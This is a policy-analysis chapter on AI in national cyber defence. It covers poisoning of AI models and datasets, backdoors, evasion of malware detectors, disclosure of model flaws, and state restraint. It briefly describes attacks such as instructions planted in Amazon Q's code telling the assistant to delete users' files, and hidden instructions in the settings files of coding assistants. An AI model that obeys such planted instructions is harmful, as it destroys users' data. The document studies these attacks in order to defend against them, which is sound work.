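More recent cases show attackers using AI developers' tools and repositories to distribute malicious code. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported models on Hugging Face containing malware that gave the attacker control of any computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner missed the malware because the files were damaged in a way that prevented detection but still let the malware run. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner, although MITRE warns that the scanner may miss other malicious files in the same format.

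In another incident that MITRE records, an attacker obtained an access token with excessive permissions for the code behind Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. The attacker added instructions telling the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon's release process then automatically included the change in an official version.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, cite a June 2026 report that a computer worm called Miasma poisoned code repositories and AI coding tools. They warn that AI agents that use poisoned repositories can spread malicious code into other software, and perhaps into the training data of future models. The effects may take weeks or months to appear.

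All these attackers planted malicious code or instructions. None of the accounts describes a backdoor trained into a model, and none attributes an attack to a state. The cases show that attackers can use the routes Hoffman described, but not that states have used them to sabotage national cyber defences.

### What each safeguard can detect

MITRE's countermeasures to poisoning, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, include keeping records of where data came from, cleaning the data and testing the finished model. In joint guidance on AI data security from May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the UK also recommended tracking the origin of data and using digital signatures. The table shows what these and other safeguards can do.

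| Safeguard | What it can catch or prevent | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Data from a suspicious source, or a sudden flood of similar files | Bad data from a source that everyone trusts |
| Signed files | Changes made after the developer signed the file | Sabotage before signing, or a stolen signing key |
| Vetting of contributors | Impostors and people with no good reason for access | A stolen account, or a patient insider |
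| Separate training environment | Direct intrusion from the internet | A backdoor in a model or dataset brought in from outside |
| Secrecy about the model | An attacker's attempts to practise on an exact copy | Theft, purchase, or a good substitute model |
| Avoiding a dependency | Any attack that relies on that supplier | Attacks on whatever replaces it |

Records of where data came from matter because a developer cannot read all of it. Suppose a language model learns from 100 million documents, and an attacker has planted 250, the number that was enough in experiments by Souly and colleagues. If the developer checks 10,000 documents at random, it has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the planted ones. To have a 95% chance, it would need to check about 1.2 million, and it would still have to recognise the planted document. Malware datasets are easier to check if the attacker has to tamper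 with a larger share of the files. If 1% are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including one.

Good records also make it easier to repair the damage. McAfee's researchers identified the mutated ransomware partly from the files' submission and compilation times. A vendor that keeps such information can remove a suspect batch and retrain its model without it, when it might otherwise have to discard the whole dataset.

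A digital signature lets users check that a file has not changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. It would help someone who downloaded an altered copy of a well-known model, if the developer had signed the original and the user checked the signature. It would not have helped Amazon Q's users, because the malicious change was already in the official release. The LockerGoga ransomware was also signed with a valid certificate.

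Human reviewers can also miss sabotage. In March 2025 Pillar Security showed that an attacker could use invisible characters to hide instructions in the settings files of AI coding assistants. GitHub, where many developers share code, added a warning about hidden text. Cursor, which makes one of the assistants, said the risk was the users' responsibility.

Testing and scanning help, but mostly against threats that the tester knows how to look for. Since October 2025, Hugging Face has shown VirusTotal's scan results beside the files it hosts, so that users can see possible dangers before downloading them (VirusTotal, 2025). Such a scan may find malware in a model's file, but it is much less likely to reveal whether the model has learned to let a marked file through.

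Hoffman argues that defenders should treat the theft of data or algorithms as a threat to a model's reliability. But they have to keep more than the parameters secret. In 2021, Kaspersky researchers attacked one of the company's own malware detectors without direct access to the model. Knowing which features of a file the detector used was enough to get most of the malware they altered past it.

A separate training environment suits a military network, but the malware data has to come from outside, and each check at the boundary delays new examples. A pumping station might avoid this dependency altogether by using a simple list of approved programs, which needs no training data.

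### When a stronger model moves the attack

Hoffman expects better defences to push attackers towards sabotaging models before deployment, so a state that hardens its models may not end up any safer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 60% chance of fooling the deployed detector and a 20% chance of sabotaging it during development. If the two attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is:

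1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 68%

The ministry then buys a hardened detector that cuts the chance of fooling it to 5%, and the total falls from 68% to 24%. If the attacker responds by putting more effort into sabotage and doubles its success rate to 40%, the total rises to 43%. Sabotage would have to succeed about 66% of the time before the ministry was worse off than at the start. On these figures, hardening the model is worthwhile even if attackers adapt.

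But making the detector harder to fool soon brings little extra benefit if nobody protects the supplier. With the chance of sabotage at 20%, cutting the chance of fooling the detector from 5% to 1% lowers the total risk only from 24% to about 21%. Halving the chance of sabotage instead lowers it to about 15%. Once a model is fairly robust, the ministry should probably spend its next pound on protecting the supplier.

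The calculation also leaves out the supplier's other customers, even though a backdoor meant for the ministry would expose them too. If the supplier serves ten countries and discovers an intruder on its training servers, ten governments could face Green's problem at once. The ministry has little reason to pay to protect all these customers, and a small open-source project may have no money to do so. This supports Hoffman's call for governments and companies to secure shared data, tools and suppliers together.

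Attackers may switch to sabotage less readily than assumed in the figures, because the target may change suppliers before the attackers can use the backdoor, and later training may weaken it.

### A national model or a foreign one

A state could try to avoid foreign suppliers by building its own models. It would then control the training data and staff, and a rival could not simply buy a copy to study. The state would also be protected from losing access when a foreign government intervenes.

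On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Customers who used them through cloud platforms also lost access, usually with no contractual remedy. The department later exempted some trusted partners, and international access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards. In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a foreign government can revoke it. A separate US executive order in June set up government reviews of frontier models before release.

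Few states can afford to replace these models. According to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI. The cost of a final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and the largest could cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024 but still depends on American chips and export conditions.

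A cheaper option is to run an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, on computers that the state controls. No foreign government can switch off the state's copy, and the model's owner cannot see the data the state enters. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They think such a model would be good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting logs and reviewing code, although it would trail the best models.

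The gap was still large in July 2026, when AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The test measured attack, so it is only a rough guide to how well the model would defend.

Running a foreign model on domestic servers does not remove sabotage introduced during training. In July 2026 an association of American technology start-ups argued that the US government should treat services operated from a rival country more strictly than published models that Americans host themselves. That distinction makes sense for the risks of spying and losing access, but a backdoor in the model's parameters would work just as well on a ministry's own servers, and the ministry probably couldn't inspect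 the training data to look for its origin.

National models are more realistic for narrow tasks such as malware detection, which need far less computing power. The difficulty is getting enough examples of attacks. If a state fills the gap from shared collections, it brings back the risk of poisoning. A national model may also have fewer outside experts looking for its flaws, and a rival would know which team to infiltrate.

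The choice can therefore differ by task. A ministry might use a foreign frontier model to search its code for vulnerabilities, since people can check each finding and the work can wait if access stops. It can tolerate much less interruption or hidden sabotage in a model that decides which files to block. For that task, a national model or a thoroughly tested local copy may be worth the lower accuracy, especially if a different supplier's product serves as a backup.

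## What to reveal about flaws and defences, and to whom

Suppose the ministry's analysts discover a way to make almost any malicious file look harmless to their detector. The vendor, other users of the product and the makers of similar products need to know, but anyone who learns the trick could use it or leak it. Similarly, if the ministry explains to rival states how it uses machine learning, they may worry less about what its software might do to them, but they may also learn how to get past its defences.

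Disclosure means telling people about a flaw so that they can act on it. Transparency between states means showing other governments how a state uses machine learning in its defence, so that they do not misinterpret it. Both can give attackers knowledge of a model that makes it easier to deceive.

### Report, fix, publish

For ordinary software, researchers and companies follow a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a bug reports it privately to the company, which confirms it, writes a patch and sends it to customers. The researcher and the company then publish the details, usually by an agreed deadline so that a slow company can't leave its customers uninformed indefinitely. If the bug affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center can help them work together before anyone publishes.

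The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each published flaw a unique identifier, so that a vendor's warning and a ministry's repair list refer to the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how an attacker reaches the software and how much damage could follow.

The routine of publishing flaws depends on having a patch. Attackers read the published details too, but customers who have installed the patch no longer have the flaw. Publication therefore puts those customers at little risk, and it warns customers who have not installed the patch.

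Skylight published its account of the Cylance bypass three days before the company's patch. A private report would have closed that gap, but no reasonable disclosure deadline would have given the company enough time to remove the weaknesses that CERT's analysts expected to remain after the patch.

### When there is no patch to wait for

In July 2022, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center held a workshop on whether existing security processes could handle flaws in AI. In the resulting report, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, describe four differences from ordinary software:

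- A model's flaws come from a complex interaction between its training data and its training algorithm, so developers struggle to predict them.
- Fixing a flaw may require expensive retraining, and sometimes no fix is feasible.
- Some organisations update their models constantly, and others adapt one central model on many devices. An attack or a remedy that works on one version may fail on another.
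- Experts often disagree about what counts as a flaw. A person wearing sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may be trying to fool it or may just want to wear sunglasses.

If nobody can fully repair a model, its owners are more likely to keep using it despite known flaws and try to limit the harm. The vendor then has no obvious date for disclosing those flaws, because early disclosure helps attackers and a complete fix may never come. It would be more sensible to disclose them once customers have had time to put another defence behind the model. Much of the work of responding would then fall to customers, such as ministries and power companies, instead of the developer.

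Participants in the workshop thought CVE, CVSS and coordinated disclosure were broad enough for many flaws in models, provided that security staff received extra training, and they did not want a separate system for AI. They disagreed about how much to publish. Many thought that developers of high-risk systems should disclose important trade-offs, such as those between security and performance, but many also said that the public should not be told about every vulnerability.

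This distinction was meant for models that influence decisions about housing, credit or healthcare, and it also suits malware detectors. The ministry should know whether its vendor gave up robustness to gain accuracy, but it does not need the vendor to publish a list of disguises that get malware past the detector.

### Who needs which details

The ministry can give different people different amounts of detail. The table shows one possible division.

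| Recipient | What helps them act | What the ministry can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Working examples and the exact model version | Almost nothing |
| Makers of similar models | The method, with enough examples to test their own products | Which organisation found the flaw |
| Operators who use the product | The type of file the model misses and which other checks catch it | Working examples |
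| Allied governments | The advice given to operators, plus any sign that a state is using the method | How investigators learned about that state |
| The public | The general weakness, once operators have had time to respond | The method |

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each one has a 1% chance of leaking the method, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients, 63% with 100 and more than 99% with 500. A method that the ministry sends to every operator will therefore probably become public. Advice to add a sandbox can go to all of them because an attacker would learn much less from it.

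When someone reports a flaw in an AI model, the makers of similar models are the people most likely not to hear about it. A researcher may find that one trick works on several companies' models, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share such reports with competitors. The paper compared 12 reporting channels run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Researchers often have to fill in a separate form for each company, and forms range from seven fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on MITRE's. Only CERT and Google ask on their forms whether the flaw is already public, although recipients consider this critical in deciding what to handle first. Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

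Their system, also called FLARE-AI, lets a researcher fill in one form and send a standard report to several developers, agencies and databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres that would sort reports by tag. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, for instance, and government agencies to reports about effects on cybersecurity. Either arrangement would inform more of the people who need to know, but would still require rules on how much detail each recipient receives.

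A central collection of unrepaired flaws would also be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their system does not store reports centrally. Security researchers tried early versions of the system on real flaws they had found, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

### Scoring a flaw that works half the time

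Severity scores suit bugs that a product either has or does not have, but a trick that fools a model usually works only some of the time, as the Cylance bypass did. The harm also depends on what other defences back up the model. It could be slight for a ministry with a good sandbox and severe for a pumping station that relies on the model alone.

A more useful record would give the attack's success rate, how much the attacker has to know, whether the attack works on other models, and which additional defences stop it. The last two would help operators most, because operators can act on them without waiting for the vendor.

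Defenders also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. Rapid7, a security vendor, objects that this system learns from attackers' past behaviour, which may not reflect what they can now do with AI. Rapid7 wants vulnerability records to show when tests have confirmed that an AI can exploit the flaw. The company has a commercial interest in how customers set their priorities, but its objection is plausible.

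So far, attackers do not seem to favour bugs that AI helped to find. Of 1,061 such vulnerabilities in a VulnCheck report on the first half of 2026, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in the period. The rate may rise as attackers get to the newer bugs, and it covers only confirmed cases. Vulnerabilities that AI finds are also mostly different from flaws in AI models, for which scattered reporting makes a comparable figure hard to produce.

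### Sharing news of attacks

Defenders also need to know which methods attackers actually use. In 2023, Musser and colleagues found that most knowledge of AI flaws came from academic research, security companies and firms' internal testers. Organisations that saw a real attack rarely told anyone. Several participants from industry and government said they would benefit from exchanging this information regularly, but they had no specialised forum for doing so in confidence. The public AI Incident Database mainly covered failures and misuse, not deliberate manipulation of models.

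By 2026 there were more places to report. Of the 12 channels in the survey by Longpre and colleagues, eight coordinate with other organisations after receiving a report and nine allow publication, but only three accept anonymous reports. A bank that admits its detector failed may worry about its customers, its insurer and other attackers, so anonymity could make it more willing to report. Some victims will not know they have anything to report, because a successful deception sets off no alarm and many security teams lack the expertise to notice one.

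A government that learned about a new deception by breaking into a rival's network has its own reason to keep quiet, because sharing the details could reveal that access and end it. The government may be able to share a signature and conceal where it came from, but the rival could still guess the source if its tool suddenly stopped working.

Hoffman's 2021 presentation *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* recommended that states share information on common threats (such as those to industrial control systems), exchange good practice on AI security and work together on robustness. Criminal threats are probably the easiest to discuss, since a gang that attacks power stations endangers rivals as well as allies.

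### The legal risk to researchers

Much of what defenders know about flaws comes from outsiders who test products without being asked. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans accessing a computer without authorisation, or damaging one by knowingly sending it a program or command. Critics have long complained that the law might cover researchers who probe systems in good faith. Many companies reduce the legal risk to researchers by publishing terms under which they may test the companies' products.

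The law does not clearly cover all attacks on models. Someone who feeds doctored files to a detector they have bought has not obviously broken into anything. But the law defines damage broadly, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so it might cover some attacks that involve no break-in. Participants in the 2022 workshop advised against a new law on "AI hacking". They thought other laws probably already covered malicious attacks, and a new one could easily be too broad.

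Three years after the workshop report, Longpre and colleagues still called for a safe harbour, which is legal protection for people who test systems in good faith. National defence would benefit, because American courts pose little threat to a foreign intelligence service looking for flaws in a ministry's detector but a greater one to an honest researcher who might find them first.

### Gold Eagle

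The US government's main new disclosure scheme is for ordinary software bugs that AI tools find. President Trump ordered it in June 2026, and the White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage the clearinghouse, and AI developers and infrastructure companies take part voluntarily. Officials want to avoid duplicate scanning, check reported bugs, prioritise them and speed up fixes. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reported a White House official's statement that a team of industry and government engineers would do this work.

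Anyone can report a bug, anonymously if they wish, through a web platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs. However, Gold Eagle cannot order a company to repair anything, and at the launch the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A month later, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected the programme to help organisations decide what to repair first.

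The number of reports is itself a problem. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a July forum on AI-enabled discovery, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). VulnCheck's researcher found that Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, but only 126 had led to published CVE records. Some of the rest may be duplicates or waiting for a patch.

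This scheme was set up to find and patch software vulnerabilities, so it has no obvious place for a flaw such as a detector trusting the wrong strings. The order gives the heads of the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) a part in the clearinghouse, according to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, and both organisations also break into foreign networks. That may give companies another reason to hesitate, since their reports might help these organisations' hackers before they help the companies' customers.

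### Keep it or report it

Governments that hack other states must decide whether to report a flaw or keep it for their own use. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide through the vulnerabilities equities process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. They weigh the value of a flaw for spying and military operations against the danger of leaving it in software that Americans also use. According to *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), even the NSA's hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor.

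WannaCry shows what can go wrong. It spread using EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows and that experts widely attribute to the NSA. Unknown hackers had leaked the tool a month earlier. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but many users had not installed it.

A simple formula captures part of the decision. Let V be the value of keeping the flaw, r the probability that somebody else will find and use it, H the harm they would do, and f the share of that harm that disclosure would prevent. The government should report the flaw if:

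f × r × H > V

Suppose, with invented figures, that V is 10, H is 100 and a good patch would prevent 80% of the harm (f = 0.8). The government should then report the flaw if r is above 12.5% and keep it if r is lower. AI tools make it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw, which is one reason to revise the process. Healey and Daniel argue that the coming flood of vulnerabilities requires changes to it, and Rapid7 has also called for an update.

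The answer is different for a flaw in a model. If disclosure would prevent only 30% of the harm because nobody can fully repair the model, r has to exceed about 33% before reporting makes sense. The same reasoning that favours reporting ordinary bugs could therefore lead a government to keep secret the flaws that are hardest to fix, protecting its own networks while leaving everyone else exposed.

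Officials can change this result by raising f. If they tell operators which second check catches the disguised files, disclosure prevents much more harm even if the model is unchanged. They should also give more weight to the danger to their own side, since a trick that fools a rival's detector may fool detectors at home. But an agency might never submit the trick for review because, as Musser and colleagues describe, it is uncertain what counts as a vulnerability in AI. A UN norm encourages states to report vulnerabilities responsibly, but it does not settle such cases.

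### Confidence-building measures

Telling a rival about defensive AI can be a confidence-building measure, a practical step, such as notification or an exchange of information, that lowers the risk of misreading another state. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a 2023 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes such measures as flexible tools for reducing mistrust or preventing escalation. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), distinguish them from arms control, in which states give up certain weapons or uses of weapons.

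Horowitz and Scharre trace the idea to the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1972 they agreed rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Horowitz and Scharre consider these measures successful but call the record elsewhere mixed. Agreements between India and China did not prevent fighting on their border in 2020, although both sides generally avoided firearms, as the agreements required. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

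These measures rely on shared interests. Horowitz and Scharre doubted in 2021 that the United States, China and Russia clearly shared any interests regarding behaviour in cyberspace. Puscas mapped the risks of AI, including attacks on models, as a basis for later talks but deliberately proposed no measures. So there was no ready-made list of measures for defensive machine learning. Horowitz and Scharre's proposals for military AI come closest, and some can be adapted.

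### What a state could show its rivals

The table sorts five kinds of information from the least to the most useful to an attacker.

| Information | What an attacker gains | How a rival could check it | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine (what the state uses defensive AI for) | Very little | By watching its behaviour for years | By publishing one policy and following another |
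| Limits on automated action | Little from general rules, a lot from exact thresholds | By looking for breaches in its own network records | By breaking the rule and hiding the source |
| Test procedures | Little about any one model | Partly, through outside observers | By testing less thoroughly than it claims |
| Test results | A guide to the weakest points | By repeating the tests, which requires the model | By leaving out the failures |
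| Model details | Almost everything needed to practise an attack | By examining the model | By handing over a model it no longer uses |

States risk least by sharing doctrine. They have long exchanged it to help one another tell defensive behaviour from offensive, according to a Lawfare article on AI and international stability. The article adds that lying is easier when a technology provides little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Defensive software provides little such evidence, because a model that monitors a power grid looks much the same from outside whatever its owner plans.

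Limits on automated action look more promising. Horowitz and Scharre argue that states can hold one another to rules for autonomous vehicles because a vehicle's behaviour is visible even if its code is not. Green could similarly promise that its defensive agents will never act on machines outside its own networks. Purple can check its own records for intrusions, even though it cannot inspect the agents.

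This check is weaker in a network than at sea. A warship is hard to disguise, but an intruder can route its traffic through other countries or imitate someone else's tools. Purple may find a suspicious agent and be unable to prove that Green sent it, or it may miss one that Green has hidden well. A declared rule still helps, because it makes a proven breach harder to explain away as normal defence.

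Green should announce the rule but not its exact settings. A rival gains little from knowing that agents may disconnect laptops but not pumping stations, whereas an exact hourly limit would show it how to overwhelm the agents.

Horowitz and Scharre also propose that states publish how they test military AI without revealing technical capabilities. They compare this to the American practice of promoting legal reviews of weapons while keeping the reviews private. They worry that each side may cut testing short for fear that the other will deploy first, and think openness about testing would ease that pressure. The main drawback they see is that a rival might learn to build more effective systems.

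For purely defensive models, that drawback may be an advantage. A rival with a reliable detector is less likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack, and has less reason to break into other networks to learn which deceptions to expect. But the state loses something if it hoped to spy on that rival.

Test results are riskier to share. If attackers learn that a detector misses 3% of disguised malware, mostly in one file format, they know where to start. Reporting only that the detector passed reveals much less, but is also weaker evidence that it works. Sharing the model itself would only make sense with close allies, or where attackers can already download it.

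### Would a rival believe it?

A statement changes a rival's mind only if an honest state is more likely to make it than a dishonest one. Suppose Purple thinks there is a 60% chance that Green's agents stay on Green's networks, and Green then announces that they do. If a state whose agents stayed on its networks would make this announcement 90% of the time, and a state whose agents did not would make it 80% of the time, Purple's estimate should rise only to about 63% under Bayes' rule.

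Green could instead let neutral experts examine the permissions that confine its agents to its own networks. If a state that kept the rule had a 60% chance of agreeing to this, and one that broke it only a 10% chance, Purple's estimate of the probability that Green kept the rule would rise to 90%. These invented figures illustrate why a measure that a rule-breaker has reason to avoid is more persuasive than a promise. The experts would also learn a good deal about Green's defences, which would make them targets for spies.

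In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the theory of such signals to the much larger problem of how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe ways for a state to "tie its hands", for instance by making a public promise that it could not break without damaging its reputation, and "foreclosure guarantees", which make the forbidden action difficult or impossible. In cyber defence, an agent with no connection to the outside world would be a modest example of such a guarantee, provided that a rival could confirm it had no connection.

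Two of the difficulties they identify also apply to Green. A promise may hold while there is little to gain by breaking it, then fail when the gains grow, as they might in a war over the island. Green's intentions may also change if it elects a new government or its present leaders change their minds. Secret operations add a third difficulty, since a broken promise damages Green's reputation only if someone can show that Green broke it.

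But Patell and Guest argue that partial reassurance may be enough to keep a rival from taking preventive action. In the power grid example, a believable signal from Purple that cut Green's estimate of the chance of an attack from 40% to 25% would have made waiting Green's better choice.

People also have to interpret the signal. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that psychology and organisational behaviour, more than the technology, will shape how people use AI in the nuclear field, and that confidence-building measures have a role there. A defence ministry that expects deceit from its rival may dismiss even a costly signal as a trick.

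### The Political Declaration on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the broadest attempt to put some of these ideas into practice. States that endorse it commit to testing their military AI rigorously, training its users, and keeping the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. They also agree to release appropriate information about how they do this. By the end of 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

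The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. Each state decides what information is appropriate to release, so a rival may learn only that a policy exists. The declaration also focuses on military AI, which leaves out much of national cyber defence because civilian agencies and private companies protect most power and water networks.

The declaration may still be useful. Horowitz and Scharre point out that officials who want better testing can cite a public commitment in arguments with their colleagues. They also warn that a state can discredit its principles by plainly acting against them. For Green and Purple, the declaration's value would depend on whether both had endorsed it and whether either could tell if the other was complying.

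### The case for staying vague

A state can have good reasons to say little about its defences. If Purple does not know which detector guards Green's grid, it cannot practise on a copy or be confident that its attack will work. A government that admits its grid has no fallback can also invite attack by showing rivals where a small effort would do great harm.

Uncertainty about a defence may also deter attacks. An attacker who suspects that some of the machines on a network are decoys has to move slowly, and a rival may overestimate a defence it can't examine. Green could lose both advantages if it explains how its system works.

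However, secrecy about a model gives Purple a reason to break in and study it, and Green may misread that intrusion in a crisis. Green cannot solve this by telling Purple what it wants to know, because those details would help Purple defeat the model. Secrecy therefore works best when Green also protects its suppliers and has a practised fallback, so that Purple finds it hard to get in and gains less if it does.

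Green gains little from being vague about everything else. If Purple does not know whether Green's agents may act abroad, it could suspect that any strange program on its network is one of them and blame Green for somebody else's intrusion. That uncertainty does not make Green's grid harder to attack. Green can keep its detector secret and still state clearly where its agents may operate, although a sudden incident would also require a channel for urgent questions.

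The detector may be less secret than Green's officials think. Vendors like to advertise government customers, tender documents may name the product, and anyone can buy many commercial detectors.

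## Restraining a state's own cyber operations

In the power grid crisis, Green discovered that Purple's hackers had spent three weeks on a contractor's training servers. Purple could have avoided a dangerous reaction from Green by forbidding the operation, or by requiring senior officials to consider first how it would look. Either rule would be unilateral restraint, a limit that a state adopts for its own benefit whether or not others follow. A norm depends on several states expecting the same behaviour of one another. Unilateral restraint needs no negotiation and can remain secret, and a state can drop it at any time.

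Patell and Guest defend restraint against the possible criticism that it helps the rival. They argue that its purpose is to make war less likely, and that a war between powerful states would be extremely damaging even for the winner. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States deliberately arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. The same reasoning applies to Purple, which could lose more from Green's alarm than it gained from the contractor's files.

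### Warning for one side, alarm for the other

Hoffman advises operators to understand how adversaries will perceive their operations and how those operations could affect machine learning systems in sensitive places. He compares the competition to poker, where a player is tempted to look at the opponent's cards beforehand because the best move depends on them.

Suppose Purple entered the servers because it feared an attack and wanted to know what Green's model could do. It might have learned that the model only watches the grid and cannot act on other networks, which would have reassured it. The operation would still be an example of the security dilemma, because Green would see only that a rival had studied the software guarding its electricity supply.

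Purple's officials could weigh the two effects before approving the intrusion. Let W be the value of the information, d the chance that Green discovers the intrusion, and A the harm Purple would suffer from Green's reaction. The operation is worthwhile only if:

W > d × A

Suppose, with invented figures, that the information's value, W, is 5 and the chance of discovery, d, is 20%. In a quiet year the harm from discovery, A, might be 10, so the expected harm is 2 and Purple goes ahead. In a crisis A might be 100, making the expected harm 20. Purple has to decide in the quiet year, but Green may not discover the intrusion until the crisis, when it checks its suppliers more carefully. If half of all discoveries happen in a crisis, the average value of A is 55 and the expected harm is 11, more than the information is worth. Leaving the servers quickly would help only a little, because old records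 could still reveal the intrusion.

American officials treat intrusions like Volt Typhoon's as preparation for conflict, but their own operations and statements can cause the same alarm. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026), the Pentagon's head of cyber policy told Congress that a purely defensive posture was "no longer sufficient" for the United States. A Chinese official who found American hackers in a power company's network could use her words as evidence that the hackers were preparing an attack.

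A state can get some warning without entering a rival's networks. US Cyber Command's "hunt forward" teams, for example, look for hostile hackers on a partner country's networks with that country's cooperation. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the command, reported in his *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that it carried out more than two dozen such missions in 2025. The missions often lead to the public release of malware samples. Like decoys, they reveal only tools already in use, and a rival may still object to American military staff working in a neighbour's networks.

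### Five rules for operators

Hoffman names the dangers but does not write a rulebook. Five rules would address most of them.

**Senior approval for operations against defensive models.** At his confirmation hearing in January 2026, Rudd said that decisions to deploy offensive cyber tools rest with civilian leaders, according to The Siasat Daily's *US warns cyber war already underway*. That safeguard could miss the theft of a model, which a government may class as spying rather than an offensive operation. The need for approval should therefore depend on the operation's target rather than its purpose, which is harder for the victim to identify. A minister would have to approve any operation that touched a rival's defensive model, its training data or the company that builds it. Operators who came across a training server would have to stop and seek approval, even if they lost access while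 waiting.

Before approving an operation, officials should assess spill-over, which is harm to people outside the target network, by finding out who else uses the model, dataset or software. If Purple poisoned a shared malware collection to mislead Green's detectors, it could also weaken detectors at home, because its own vendors may train on the same collection. Purple could not easily warn those vendors without revealing what it had done.

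**A state should not weaken defences in ways that others could exploit.** Hoffman describes a state that sabotages the systems protecting a rival's infrastructure, which lets a third party attack and set off a crisis. The rival might well blame the saboteur for the attack. Other groups may also have years to find a planted backdoor. If ten groups each have an independent 2% chance of finding it in any year, the chance that at least one finds it within five years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Purple could let its spies copy models, with approval, but forbid them to alter any. Copying also carries a risk, since hackers might steal the copy from Purple.

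A state that gives its malware more autonomy to avoid detection can still restrict it beforehand to named networks and set it to stop working after a fixed date. Neither limit requires operators to contact the malware again. If the malware is an AI agent, ordinary software should enforce both limits, as with defensive agents.

One restraint is to bar software from automatically counter-attacking outside the state's own network. Attackers often route traffic through other people's computers, so the apparent source may be a hospital in a neutral country. If software struck back after each of 200 serious incidents a year and identified the source correctly 95% of the time, it would hit ten innocent networks a year. An attacker who knew of a persistent flaw in the defender's model could also use it to choose the victim. Two states with automatic counter-attacks might react to each other's responses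 before anyone had time to intervene. A defender loses little by giving up this option, because it can still block the traffic and disconnect its own machines.

All five rules have drawbacks. Senior approval takes time, and Purple may miss a warning it needed. The rules also do nothing to stop a rival from breaking into Purple's networks. The ban on automatic counter-attack is the easiest to justify because Purple gives up so little by adopting it, while the approval rule depends on senior officials having the time and knowledge to examine each request properly.

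### Persistent engagement

Under persistent engagement, American forces contest adversaries' operations every day instead of waiting for a major attack. The doctrine is closely linked to "defend forward", which means confronting hostile hackers near where they operate. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy and a defence law passed that year allowed Cyber Command to operate more aggressively against foreign infrastructure, according to Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America*.

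Supporters claim that this stabilises competition in two ways. Repeated contact shows each side what the other will tolerate, and constant pressure uses up time and money that attackers would otherwise spend on attacks. Rudd makes a version of the second argument when he says that sharing information with more than a hundred companies makes adversaries' campaigns "more expensive for them and less consequential for us".

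Hoffman doubts that persistent engagement would remain stabilising if machine learning were widely used. If any contact with a defensive model might reveal how to defeat it, the daily contact that persistent engagement involves would keep giving a rival reason for alarm. He does not call for an end to the strategy, but he thinks the United States should examine what machine learning means for its assumption that contact is stabilising.

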